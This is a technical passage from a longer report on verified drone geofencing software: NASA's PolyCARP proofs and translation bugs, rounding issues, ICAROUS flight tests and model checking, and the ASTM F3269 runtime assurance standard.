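NASA's *PolyCARP* (Algorithms for Computations with Polygons) is an open-source library that contains both methods. ICAROUS builds its geofence on it, and Safeguard also uses both methods. NASA publishes the code with a mathematical model of it in PVS, a proof assistant from the research institute SRI. An engineer defines an algorithm in PVS, states a theorem about it and builds the proof step by step. PVS accepts only steps that follow logically. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle write in *The MINERVA Software Development Process* (2018) that the proofs mostly need basic algebra. They are difficult because the algorithms branch into many cases, and a person checking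 them on paper could easily miss one.

One theorem concerns the function that decides whether a ray crosses an edge. PolyCARP casts its ray north. For a drone at $s$ and an edge from $p_i$ to $p_{i+1}$, the function returns "true" exactly when there are numbers $r \ge 0$ and $0 \le t \le 1$ such that

$$(1-t)\,p_i + t\,p_{i+1} = s + (0, r)$$

The left side is a point on the edge, and the right side is a point $r$ metres north of the drone. Since $t$ can be 0 or 1, a ray through a corner touches both edges that meet there. The theorem is true, but a program that only added up these answers would still make the mistake at C, so PolyCARP also shifts corners that lie too close to the ray.

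When a drone has already crossed the boundary, PolyCARP finds the nearest edge and suggests a recovery point to fly to. The researchers also proved that the chosen edge is the nearest one, provided the polygon passes the same kind of checks that Safeguard runs before take-off. They proved as well that a suggested point inside the polygon passes the library's own inside test.

That test comes in two forms, "definitely in" and "definitely out", and a point very close to an edge may satisfy neither. A geofence can require "definitely in" for a stay-in region and "definitely out" for a stay-out region. The algorithm that Stevens and colleagues describe has a single test, which classes any point within the buffer distance of an edge as outside. This is cautious for a stay-in region but not for a stay-out region, where a drone 4 metres inside the forbidden zone would pass if the buffer were 5 metres.

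The machine-checked proofs also rest on the assumption that a point is outside the polygon if its winding number is zero. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, support this assumption with a PVS proof that the winding number method always agrees with a different algorithm. Proving it directly might require the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Mathematicians proved that theorem over a century ago, and *A proof of Jordan curve theorem based on the sweepline algorithm* (2026) treats ray casting and the winding number as proofs of its polygon case. The missing step is therefore a gap in the machine-checked proof and gives little reason to doubt the method.

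### Four bugs in the translation

A proof about a model does not rule out mistakes in translating the model into code. PolyCARP's developers translated their PVS definitions into Java, C++ and Python by hand and checked for errors with MINERVA (Mirrored Implementation Numerically Evaluated against Rigorously Verified Algorithms), a process that runs the code and the proved model on the same inputs and compares the results.

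The test set was as large as Safeguard's, with 500 polygons that the researchers made by randomly distorting, rotating and reordering 18 basic shapes. They placed many of the points where errors were likely, such as on an edge, next to a corner or exactly in line with a corner. The comparison exposed four bugs.

| Code | Mistake | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest edge (Java) | The loop stopped before the last edge | A drone that needed to move 2 metres got a recovery point almost 700 metres away |
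| Polygon check (C++) | The loop stopped before the last corner | The program rejected valid polygons |
| Recovery point (C++) | With no good point available, the code returned a failed candidate instead of the drone's own position | The recovery point was about 9 kilometres away |
| Direction at a corner (Java and C++) | The code compared an edge with itself instead of with the next edge | A drone that should have moved about 410 metres got its own position back |

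The two loop errors are almost identical, and the developers could not explain why they made the same mistake twice. The 9-kilometre error came from a polygon that the library's checks would have rejected, so it would not have occurred in proper use. The other two recovery bugs could have sent a real drone to the wrong place or left it outside its region.

None of the four bugs was in the inside/outside test. Three were in the recovery code, which Safeguard does not need because it only warns and terminates the flight. This supports the Safeguard team's decision to leave manoeuvres out of the device. After the fixes, the code and the model agreed on every test. Narkawicz and colleagues say this kind of comparison increases confidence but is not an absolute guarantee.

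### Why rounding matters

The PVS proofs treat coordinates as real numbers, with unlimited digits. A computer usually stores each one as a floating-point number, which in the common double-precision format keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. Every calculation may round its result. *ReFlow* (Titolo, 2023), a set of NASA slides, lists the 1991 failure of a Patriot missile battery as an example of the danger.

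The rounding error in a geofence check is tiny, but the program uses the rounded number to choose between branches. A corner slightly south of due west belongs to the south-west quadrant. If rounding puts it exactly due west, the program assigns it to the north-west quadrant, and the score for the edge changes by a whole unit. *Fast Floating-Point Filters for Robust Predicates* (2022) gives an example in which a point lies almost exactly on the side shared by two triangles. A winding-number program gave wrong and contradictory answers for the two triangles.

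Errors next to an edge are harmless because a trillionth of a metre doesn't matter. Ray casting can also fail far from any edge. The drone at (50, 50) is 50 metres from the nearest edge, but its ray passes through corner C. If rounding affects the calculations for BC and CD differently, the program may count both edges or neither, and place the drone outside. PolyCARP moves the corner to avoid this.

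Moscato and colleagues warn in their abstract of wrong answers far from the edges, but their evidence for the winding number is weaker than that warning. Their example is an edge from (1, 1) to (3, 2) and a drone at about (4, 1.0000000000000001). If the units are kilometres, the drone is 1.4 km from the edge. The exact score for the edge is -1, but the computer gets 0.

However, the previous edge ends at the same corner and uses the same rounded quadrant. If that edge starts in the south-west, its score changes from 0 to -1, so the total is still right. The researchers mention a conjecture that such errors always cancel when the drone is far from the polygon's edges, but they know of no proof. They did find a wrong answer for a whole polygon, for a point almost on the boundary.

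### A version that is right or gives a warning

Moscato and colleagues removed the need for the conjecture by changing the program's comparisons. Suppose the program needs to know whether a calculated number $x$ is at least zero, and its rounding error is at most $\varepsilon$. The new program answers

$$\begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } x \ge \varepsilon \\ \text{no} & \text{if } x < -\varepsilon \\ \text{warning} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

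If $x$ is at least $\varepsilon$, the exact value cannot be negative, so "yes" is correct, and "no" is correct by similar reasoning. A warning in any comparison becomes a warning for the whole polygon. For coordinates between -1,000 and 1,000 metres, subtracting the drone's position from a corner's introduces an error of at most about $3.6 \times 10^{-12}$ metres, much less than the width of an atom.

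PRECiSA, a NASA tool, calculated these bounds and generated the new C program from the PVS model, with annotations describing what each function must do. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, turned the annotations into mathematical statements, which the researchers proved in PVS. These proofs guarantee that whenever the C program returns "inside" or "outside", the exact algorithm would give the same answer. Generating the code also avoids the hand translation that produced the four bugs. This work covered only the winding number, not the recovery functions.

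The drawback is an occasional warning, even away from the boundary. The drone at (50, 50) triggers one because C is exactly level with it, so the program cannot determine which quadrant C is in. These warnings occur along north-south and east-west lines through every corner. The lines are so thin that a moving drone would almost never be on one at the moment of a check. A designer would probably want the geofence to wait for the next position reading, because cutting the power in the middle of the field would make no sense.

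Tests of an earlier version of the method show how rarely random testing reaches these cases. In *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*, Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018) scattered random points over a square around a geofence. The exact calculation, the ordinary program and the new program gave the same result for every point. When they chose points very close to the edges, the new program always gave a warning, and about half of the warnings were unnecessary. Safeguard's test with a million random points was therefore good at catching gross mistakes but poor at catching rounding errors.

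In 2019, proving the statements in PVS still took some expertise. *Taming Floating-Point Rounding Errors with Proofs* (Titolo, 2025) describes later tools that generate and verify the C code automatically, and have done so for the geofencing algorithm.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume a flat map, but an operator enters corners as latitude and longitude on a curved Earth. A straight line between two corners on the map is not quite the shortest path between them on the ground. Neeley and Narkawicz (2017), in *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges*, proved limits on how far apart these two paths can be for the type of map that Safeguard and ICAROUS use. If both corners are within one nautical mile of the map's centre, the paths are at most 0.1 millimetres apart.

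The position of the map's centre can matter for a long corridor, like those in NASA's cargo study. The proved limit on the error of a straight edge of 60 nautical miles is 0.83 metres if the centre is at the edge's midpoint, but 6.5 metres if it is at one end. These limits are for a perfectly spherical Earth. For the slightly flattened shape that GPS uses, the researchers estimated larger differences at corners 15 nautical miles from the centre, about 0.58 metres instead of 0.10.

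Position error is a bigger problem. The theorems take the drone's coordinates as given, but an ordinary GPS error of a few metres is about a trillion times larger than the rounding error that Moscato and colleagues dealt with. False satellite signals, which *Computing on the Fly* (2026) lists as a weakness of geofences, can make the position error even larger.

The proofs also cannot show that the operator entered the right polygon, because a well-formed outline of a neighbouring field would pass all of PolyCARP's checks.

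The inside/outside test also covers only the drone's present position. Safeguard separately calculates the room needed for a fall, while Stevens and colleagues assume a boundary conservative enough to leave time to react.

Finally, the proof of the C code depends on the compiler translating the code faithfully and the processor executing it correctly. A memory fault, for example, could alter a corner after the polygon had passed every check.

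## ICAROUS: software that steers the aircraft away from boundaries

PolyCARP can detect that a drone has left its permitted area and suggest where it should go, but other software has to fly the drone there. NASA's open-source ICAROUS (Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems) does this. It checks for boundaries and other aircraft ahead, plans a route that avoids them and sends the commands to the autopilot. Safeguard can only warn the autopilot or end the flight, whereas ICAROUS is designed to keep the drone safe and still complete the mission.

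ICAROUS runs on a second onboard computer, alongside an ordinary autopilot such as ArduPilot or PX4. NASA's *A Brief Introduction* explains that ICAROUS relies on the autopilot for basic flight control.

### Monitors, resolvers and a decision maker

ICAROUS is a collection of small programs that exchange messages. In *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues describe monitors that look for problems, resolvers that calculate manoeuvres and a decision maker that coordinates them.

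One monitor uses PolyCARP to predict geofence violations. Another uses DAIDALUS, a NASA library that also has machine-checked proofs, to predict when the drone will come too close to another aircraft. A third checks for deviations from the flight plan. A monitor that predicts a conflict reports how severe it is, how much time remains and when it will be too late to avoid it.

A monitor can also suggest a simple manoeuvre that prevents the conflict it detects, but the manoeuvre may cause a different one. If another drone is approaching head-on and there is a fence on the right, turning right would avoid the drone but cross the fence. Resolvers handle such cases by planning a route that satisfies several constraints at once. Some search a grid for a short path, while others try random paths.

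The decision maker has separate rules for take-off, climb, cruise, approach and landing. When a monitor reports a conflict, the decision maker calls a resolver and ignores commands from the mission software, such as a program that inspects power lines. The mission resumes once all conflicts are over. ICAROUS cannot respond to a problem that no monitor covers. In 2018, for example, it had no monitor for a failing battery.

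ICAROUS can also include unverified software. Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues describe the original 2016 design in *ICAROUS*. A verified resolver calculates the range of safe manoeuvres, and an unverified optimiser may pick the one that best suits the mission. A verified check then tests the optimiser's choice. If the optimiser fails to find an answer, the resolver can still supply a safe manoeuvre. This design applies the Simplex idea from the sorting example inside the safety software.

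### How far from the fence the drone has to react

A drone that brakes at a fence needs room to stop, and its computer needs time to notice the fence. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, calculated the distance at which a warning must come. Suppose the drone approaches the fence at a closing speed of $c$ and gets a new position every $\Delta$ seconds. It may reach the warning distance just after an update, in which case it flies another $c\Delta$ metres before the computer finds out. The position may also be wrong. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the researchers allow $2\sigma$ for this. Finally, a drone that slows down at a rate of $a$ needs $c^2/2a$ to stop. The warning distance is the sum:

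$$d = c\Delta + 2\sigma + \frac{c^2}{2a}$$

For example, a drone might fly at 8 metres per second, get five position updates a second, have a position uncertainty of 1 metre and brake at 2 metres per second squared. The three terms are then 1.6 metres for the update interval, 2 metres for position uncertainty and 16 metres for braking, a total of 19.6 metres. Braking accounts for most of the distance, so doubling the update rate would save less than a metre, while braking at 5 metres per second squared would cut the total to 10 metres.

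Solving the same equation for $c$ gives the fastest safe approach at any distance:

$$c_{\max} = a\left(\sqrt{\Delta^2 + \frac{2(d - 2\sigma)}{a}} - \Delta\right)$$

With the same settings, the drone may approach the fence at up to 5.3 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 3.1 when it is 5 metres away. At 2 metres it is not allowed to move closer, because its position error could be as large as that distance.

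Closing speed is the part of the velocity directed straight at the fence. A drone flying at 8 metres per second that meets the fence at an angle of 30 degrees closes at 4 metres per second and needs 6.8 metres of distance. If it flies parallel to the fence, it needs only the 2 metres for position error, so it can follow a boundary closely at full speed.

The researchers proved in PVS that the speed limit keeps the drone from reaching an edge, but only where the update interval and the position error are negligible, so the proof supports only the braking term. The $2\sigma$ allowance is also modest for a safety system. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 2 per cent of readings place the drone more than $2\sigma$ farther from the fence than it is. The formula has no term for wind or for an autopilot that is slow to start braking.

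A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the researchers suggest replacing the braking term with the aircraft's turn radius. At 20 metres per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the radius is about 41 metres.

### Trimming the pilot's command

Besides triggering a warning, the speed limit can restrict the pilot's commands. Balachandran and colleagues built it into a filter, called a reference governor, between the pilot and the drone's controller. At each step, the filter multiplies the commanded velocity by a number β between 0 and 1. It uses a model of the drone to predict the closing speed over the next few moments and picks the largest β that keeps the drone within the limit. When the fence is far away, β is 1 and the command passes through unchanged.

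The researchers write that the filter removes the components of a command that would lead to a violation. In their equations, though, the same β multiplies the speeds in both horizontal directions. Suppose a pilot commands 3 metres per second along a wall and 1 metre per second towards it, at a point where the limit on speed towards the wall is 0.5 metres per second. The filter sets β to 0.5, which also slows the drone to 1.5 metres per second along the wall, even though only its speed towards the wall needed to be reduced.

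They tested the filter in a simulated building inspection, with a stay-out region around the building and random noise added to the commands to imitate a human pilot. The drone entered the region in several places without the filter but stayed out with it. The filter also kept the drone out of a region with a more awkward shape. The simulated drone flew slowly, at no more than about 1.5 metres per second, and the filter did not account for errors in the sensors or in the model.

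*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, by Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), applies a related method to aircraft that must keep moving. A control barrier function $h$ is a number that is positive when the aircraft is safe, such as its distance from the fence. The filter enforces

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a function that rises with $h$ and is zero at the fence. The aircraft may therefore approach quickly from far away but ever more slowly as it gets close. If $\alpha(h)$ is half of $h$ per second, an aircraft 20 metres from the fence may close at only 10 metres per second. At a flying speed of 60, it has to be almost parallel to the fence by then. Among all the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to what the flight controller asked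 for.

An aeroplane makes this harder because its controls do not affect the closing speed directly. It has to roll into a bank and start turning before the closing speed falls. Molnar and colleagues compared ways of building this sequence into $h$, and in simulation their filter kept an aircraft away from both a fence and other aircraft. However, the guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command. The researchers tuned the filter to keep its commands reasonable in the simulations, but the guarantee would not hold for a real aircraft that had to turn more sharply than its wings allow.

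Runtime assurance with a geofence has also flown on a jet, the X-62 test aircraft. According to the magazine Aerospace America, human pilots tried to break the geofence, altitude and g-force limits of its Guardrails system and failed.

### Flights around closed intersections

NASA flight-tested ICAROUS, which re-routes the aircraft instead of trimming its commands. *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, by Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, describes 123 flights at Langley between June 2017 and March 2018, many of them with ICAROUS and Safeguard on the same octocopter. The main route followed about 1.1 kilometres of streets.

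In February 2018, the researchers marked two intersections as stay-out regions and gave the octocopter a route that ran through both. The octocopter flew at 8 metres per second and a height of 40 metres. Before each intersection, ICAROUS took over from the autopilot, steered the aircraft around the region and handed control back. It did this in both directions.

In a March flight that combined several problems, one waypoint lay outside the stay-in region, so Safeguard issued a warning and ICAROUS backed the octocopter away. After several attempts, ICAROUS rejected the waypoint and went on to the next one. Nothing on board could change the route in the earlier Safeguard tests, so the autopilot had kept returning to a forbidden zone. ICAROUS added that ability to change the route.

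Later in the flight, a second drone crossed the octocopter's path at a height of 60 metres, 20 metres above it. ICAROUS ignored the height difference, as the test required, and tried to keep 12 metres of horizontal distance. When the researchers replotted the data, they found that the octocopter was already closer than that as it made its first turn. The octocopter then turned back the way it had come, waited for the other drone to clear and resumed its route.

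Moore and colleagues report that ICAROUS and Safeguard performed as expected, based on a visual inspection of the data. The detailed analysis was still to come, so the flights are a good demonstration but do not give a failure rate.

*High Density Vertiplex Flight Test Report* (Mcswain, 2023) describes a problem that the earlier flights had not exposed. The tests were for a NASA project on busy take-off and landing sites for air taxis, with small drones standing in for the taxis. On 30 March 2022, the team extended a geofence across a drone's route to see whether ICAROUS would fly around it. The drone was then approaching another section of the fence and was about to turn 90 degrees left. ICAROUS reacted earlier than it had in simulation and turned right. The crew had expected a left turn, so they aborted the manoeuvre by sending the drone back to its launch point. On the second attempt,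 they let ICAROUS continue, and the drone followed the fence and finished its route.

Mcswain judges the first run successful overall because the data showed that ICAROUS had planned an acceptable path. The problem had not appeared in simulation because the simulated position data was too smooth and the drone model too simple. The abort still matters because the crew could not tell an unexpected but safe manoeuvre from a malfunction. Safeguard's response is harsher but much easier to predict. A display of the planned path would help, and Mcswain notes the value of this information during automated manoeuvres.

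### The sense-and-avoid tests

The best numerical evidence on ICAROUS concerns encounters with other aircraft. *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations* (Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues, 2019) reports on ISAAC, a series of tests in which an octocopter running ICAROUS met either a small fixed-wing drone or a Cirrus SR-22, a light aircraft with a pilot on board. The octocopter flew at 10 metres per second, the other drone at 20 and the Cirrus at about 51. The intruders held their course, and the octocopter could turn but not climb or descend.

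The researchers set the required horizontal separation at 1,000 or 2,000 feet. They also varied the alerting time, which is how long before a predicted loss of separation ICAROUS starts to act.

| Intruder | Encounters | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone | 16 | 0 |
| Cirrus SR-22 | 26 | 16 |

A loss of separation means the aircraft came closer than the chosen distance, in these tests by 14 to 1,000 feet. The pilots kept the aircraft on separate paths for safety, so a loss did not necessarily mean a near-collision. None of the 16 encounters with the drone produced a loss, which is encouraging but also compatible with a loss rate of about one in six.

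The Cirrus covers about a kilometre in 20 seconds, while the octocopter can move only 200 metres (about 660 feet) out of its way in that time. Consiglio and colleagues attribute 15 of the 16 losses to the settings and the test site. The crew had to keep the drone in sight, so some encounters began with the aircraft too close together or already inside the required distance. The best setting was 2,000 feet with a 20-second alert. The researchers call it effective in every encounter they tried, but they tried it only five times with the Cirrus.

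In the remaining loss, the octocopter unexpectedly slowed to about half a metre per second, possibly because of its autopilot. ICAROUS looked for a safe heading 21 seconds before the closest approach and found none, since turning a nearly stationary drone hardly changes where it will be. It did find changes of speed and height that would have avoided the loss, but it could not act on them because the developers had not yet connected those options to the decision maker. ICAROUS did not find a usable heading until 16 seconds before the closest approach, and the Cirrus passed 759 feet away.

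ICAROUS also depends on data about the other aircraft, which in these tests came from ADS-B, a radio system that aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The octocopter received more than 90 per cent of the messages at full power, but strong vibration coincided with gaps in reception of up to 10 seconds. In a head-on encounter with the Cirrus, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by about 600 metres in that time. Detecting aircraft that do not broadcast would require another sensor, such as radar or a camera.

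### Turning requirements into monitors

Proofs exist for some of the algorithms in ICAROUS, but not for the whole system. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes Monitoring ICAROUS, a NASA project to check the complete system in flight. An engineer writes a sentence stating what the drone must do, and a chain of tools turns it into a program that checks for violations.

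The researchers' example is a requirement to remain at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from an intruder while flying. The engineer enters it in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English with fixed slots, such as which component the requirement applies to and when. In this form, the example says that in flight mode the aircraft shall always satisfy

$$\text{horizontal distance} > 250 \;\text{ or }\; \text{vertical distance} > 50$$

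The "or" is needed because an aircraft directly overhead is acceptable if it is high enough. FRET shows the engineer a diagram of the sentence's meaning and translates the sentence into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for statements about time. Ogma, a prototype tool, converts the formula into the language of Copilot, another NASA tool, which produces a C program with predictable memory use and running time. Ogma also generates the code that connects the monitor to ICAROUS's messages.

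Translating a requirement into a formula can change it, even in an example this short. The original sentence requires "at least 250 ft", while the formula requires more than 250 ft. The difference is too small to matter in flight, but the monitor enforces the formula, so someone still has to check it against the sentence.

These monitors alert the operator, who can then bring the drone back to a safe state, but do not steer the drone themselves. They use ICAROUS's own data, so a position error would affect both the monitors and ICAROUS. The work was still in progress in 2020. Each new requirement produced new code that someone had to install on the aircraft before the flight, so the researchers suggested preparing common monitors in advance and letting the operator fill in the numbers.

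### What model checking found

Model checking searches every possible behaviour of a simplified model for one that breaks a rule. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Humphrey and Muñoz used the Spin tool to apply it to ICAROUS's decision maker, with a particular fault in mind. The part of the software that starts the flight plan did not trigger by itself after take-off, so the developers had added code to start it manually.

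They modelled the decision maker, the program that passes on its commands and the simulator around them, and left out the geofence and traffic software. The search exposed three errors:

- The flight plan was waiting for a variable to change to "flight", but no part of the program ever changed it. The model went around in circles after take-off.
- Once the researchers had fixed this, the software sent the same flight plan again and again.
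- When landing took priority over the flight plan, the software skipped the steps that should have closed the plan down properly.

These errors were all in the code that decides which part of the software is in charge and that hands control to an avoidance manoeuvre and back. None was in a geofence calculation, so a proof that PolyCARP is correct would not reveal them.

With the corrections, the model satisfied the rules. An experimental version of the real software then passed 43 of the developers' 44 tests. The failed test involved the traffic monitor, which the model did not include. The researchers also could not check some longer rules, because the number of cases grew too large for the computer. They modelled a version that runs one step at a time in simulation, but on an aircraft the programs run in parallel. The order in which they run sometimes makes the tests fail.

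### ICAROUS and Safeguard compared

ICAROUS has the authority to manoeuvre, and Safeguard has the independence to act when everything else has failed.

| | ICAROUS | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Action at a boundary | Steers around it, backs away or lands | Warns the autopilot, then ends the flight |
| Position data | Usually from the autopilot | From its own sensors |
| Needs a working autopilot | Yes | Not if it cuts the power |
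| Boundaries | Can change during the flight | Fixed before take-off |
| Other aircraft | Avoids those it can detect | Has no information about them |
| NASA software class | C (in 2022) | B, which is stricter |

ICAROUS can move the aircraft only through the autopilot, so it could not steer away from a boundary if the autopilot froze. Updating boundaries during the flight is useful if, for example, firefighters suddenly need the airspace, but a bad message could also change the boundaries.

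NASA planned for ICAROUS to handle ordinary conflicts and respond to Safeguard's warnings, while Safeguard kept the ability to end the flight. In the Langley flights, however, the researchers connected both of Safeguard's output lines to ICAROUS, which passed the landing command on to the autopilot. The terminate line therefore did not bypass the autopilot, although Safeguard is designed so that it does.

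An operator using both systems would have to coordinate the distances at which they act. A drone flying at 8 metres per second at a height of 30 metres travels 19.8 metres forward as it falls, so Safeguard would end the flight at least that far from the fence. The braking formula gives 19.6 metres for the same speed. If ICAROUS started braking only at that distance, Safeguard would already have cut the power. ICAROUS needs to act earlier, preferably before Safeguard's warning at about 25 metres.

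### Status in 2026

ICAROUS remains a research prototype. NASA describes it as "a research in progress" on its project page, and Humphrey and Muñoz call the version they studied a "prototype". Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the project's own list of releases, in which the latest is version 2.2.6 from January 2022.

NASA has continued to use ICAROUS in research. It provided the detect-and-avoid function in the 2022 air-taxi flights, and by 2024 NASA was running it in simulations for the Air Mobility Pathfinders project to study how air taxis could share the airspace. NASA also offers *CRoss-Application Translator for Operational Unmanned Systems (CRATOUS)*, a free program that lets OpenUxAS, the US Air Force Research Laboratory's mission software for drones, use some of ICAROUS's functions. There is no public sign that a commercial operator relies on ICAROUS to enforce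 a geofence.

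## ASTM F3269: the industry standard for runtime assurance

Safeguard and ICAROUS address the same problem, but their designers divided it up differently and used different names for the parts. ASTM F3269, a voluntary technical standard published by ASTM International, provides a common scheme. It lists the parts of a runtime assurance system and the requirements for each, and gives a way to work out when the system protects the aircraft.

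### From the 2017 edition to the 2021 edition

The nine-page first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was for manufacturers who wanted to show an aviation authority that a drone would stay within safe limits even though some of its software could not be certified by the usual methods. The current 21-page edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM's catalogue listed it as active in March 2026, and it is included in ASTM's 2026 volume of aircraft standards.

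The revision widened the standard's scope and dropped the words "flight" and "unmanned" from its title. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who are members of the working group, explain in their article *ASTM F3269* that runtime assurance can also supervise a single part of an aircraft, such as its engine. The standard therefore refers to the "larger system", which may be the whole aircraft or one part of it.

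The revision also changed the meaning of "complex function", the term for the supervised component. In 2017 it meant software whose behaviour is hard to predict, for example because it uses machine learning. Since 2021 it has meant any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance. The term now covers a simple sensor without development records, and can cover a human pilot, but excludes even a huge program if it is fully certified.

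F3269 sets no failure rate, buffer width or reaction time. Designers use it to write requirements into their own aircraft's specification, then verify the aircraft against that specification. Two products could both comply with F3269 and differ greatly in safety, because each designer chooses these values.

### How the parts work together

In normal operation, the complex function controls the aircraft through a switch. The input manager checks sensor data before other parts use it. The safety monitor uses the checked data to detect behaviour that could lead to an unsafe state. If it finds any, it makes the switch hand control to a recovery function, such as a program that brakes, climbs or lands.

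The switch must always pass on commands from exactly one source, and only the monitor may choose that source. Otherwise, the motors might receive the autopilot's command to accelerate together with the recovery function's command to brake, and the aircraft would behave in a way that nobody had tested.

If a system has several monitors, one may recommend a climb to avoid traffic while another recommends a descent to stay below an altitude limit. A component called the arbitrator then has to choose. The designer must rank the recovery functions by priority, and ASTM suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. Nagarajan and colleagues list this choice among the problems that need more research.

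The monitor may watch the complex function's commands, the aircraft's behaviour or both. For a geofence, watching only the commands would be a poor choice, because an autopilot could send reasonable commands while a strong wind carried the drone over the fence.

### What "assured" means

Under F3269, a component or a piece of data is "assured" if there is enough evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery functions must all be assured. A safety assessment of what could happen if the complex function failed determines the level. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these four functions need the same level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For example, if an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the four functions that supervise the autopilot need level A, but the autopilot can be an ordinary commercial product.

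Recovery functions may use only assured data, but many sensors on a drone are cheap and have no development records. The input manager assures their data by checking it in two ways. Data conditioning rejects or corrects values that make no sense on their own, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. Dynamic consistency checking uses a model of how the aircraft behaves to compare independent measurements. If a drone's GPS position jumps 50 metres in a fifth of a second while its inertial sensors register steady flight, at least one of the measurements is wrong.

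The standard's example of consistency checking is weaker than its definition. In the example, software checks that a compass reading falls between 0 and 360 degrees, which is data conditioning rather than consistency checking. A designer who followed only the example would miss a heading that is within that range but wrong.

Data can pass both checks and still be false if the measurements fail together, as Safeguard's two GPS-based sources could.

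### Bounds, thresholds and four scenarios

F3269 uses two limits. The aircraft must never cross the predefined bounds, and any crossing counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system. The trigger threshold lies inside those bounds, and the monitor switches to a recovery function when the aircraft crosses it. The recovery region lies between the two limits. In Safeguard, the hard boundary is the predefined bound, and the terminate boundary is the trigger threshold.

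The standard describes four scenarios. The table applies them to a drone with a threshold 20 metres inside its fence and a recovery function that brakes the drone and backs it away.

| Scenario | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | The drone never comes within 20 metres of the fence | The autopilot keeps control |
| b | The drone crosses the threshold, and the recovery function brings it back | The autopilot regains control |
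| c | The drone stops 8 metres from the fence, but its autopilot still commands it to fly out | The recovery function keeps control |
| d | The recovery function brakes, but a gust carries the drone over the fence | The runtime assurance system has failed |

In scenario c, the system has worked as intended even though the mission is over. However, the drone's battery will run out if it keeps hovering, so the monitor must be able to switch from one recovery function to another, such as from hovering to landing.

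Scenario d counts as a failure whether the cause was the autopilot, the weather or a slow monitor, so a designer cannot excuse a crossing by blaming the component that the system was supposed to supervise.

People use "geofence" for either limit. The standard includes an example from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which studied cargo drones over unpopulated land. If a drone violates its geofence, the system ends the flight so that the drone does not reach a populated area. The geofence here is the trigger threshold, and the edge of the populated area is the bound. A regulator needs to know which line a manufacturer means, because it is normal for a drone to cross the threshold but not the bound.

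Both limits may move during flight, as Safeguard's terminate boundary does when the drone changes speed. ASTM warns that moving limits can be imprecise and may need an extra margin. For example, in NASA's first real power cut, the drone travelled farther than Safeguard's fall calculation had predicted.

### Measuring every delay

The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows how the 2017 text divided up this time:

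$$T_{\text{recovery}} = T_{\text{input}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{start}} + T_{\text{manoeuvre}}$$

The input delay covers the sensors and the input manager, and the decision delay covers the monitor and the switch. The recovery function then needs time to start and complete its manoeuvre.

Suppose a drone flies at 8 metres per second towards a fence, with an input delay of 0.3 seconds, a decision delay of 0.1 seconds and a starting delay of 0.1 seconds. It travels 4 metres before it begins to brake. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 4 seconds and 16 metres. The threshold therefore has to be at least 20 metres from the fence, plus a margin for position error and wind.

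The time between readings matters too. ASTM notes that an aircraft may cross the threshold and the bound in the same time step. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and gets one position update per second could be inside a 15-metre recovery region's inner edge at one update and outside the fence at the next. The monitor would then have had no chance to act. (Faster updates or a wider recovery region would solve the problem.)

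### Coverage

A recovery function helps only if a monitor triggers it, and a monitor helps only if a recovery function can deal with the problem. F3269 calls the conditions in which both work the coverage of the system. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the set of operating points at which the designer can show, before use, that monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour. Let $D_{RF_i}$ be the set at which recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe or restore its function. The coverage is

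$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_{i} D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_{j} D_{M_j}\right)$$

A point is covered if at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work there. For example, a drone might have a GPS monitor that works under open sky and a ground-beacon monitor that works near its base. Its two recovery functions might be braking, which works only in light wind, and cutting the power, which keeps the drone inside the fence only below 30 metres.

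| Conditions | Monitor that works | Recovery that works | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, light wind, 100 m high | GPS | Braking | Yes |
| Open field, strong wind, 20 m high | GPS | Power cut | Yes |
| Open field, strong wind, 100 m high | GPS | None | No |
| Among tall buildings near the base, light wind, 100 m high | Beacons | Braking | Yes |
| Among tall buildings far from the base, light wind, 100 m high | None | Braking | No |

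F3269 provides no assurance outside the system's coverage, so the designer must ensure that the system operates only within it. For each gap in coverage, Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer can either develop another monitor or recovery function or forbid operation there.

A ban on flying in strong wind is easy to enforce before take-off but harder once the drone is in the air. In this example, the drone would need to come down below 30 metres before the wind became too strong for braking. The edge of the coverage then becomes another limit, with its own monitor and threshold. ASTM also notes that coverage may be split into separate areas. A drone cannot fly between them without crossing the gap, so some may be of no practical use.

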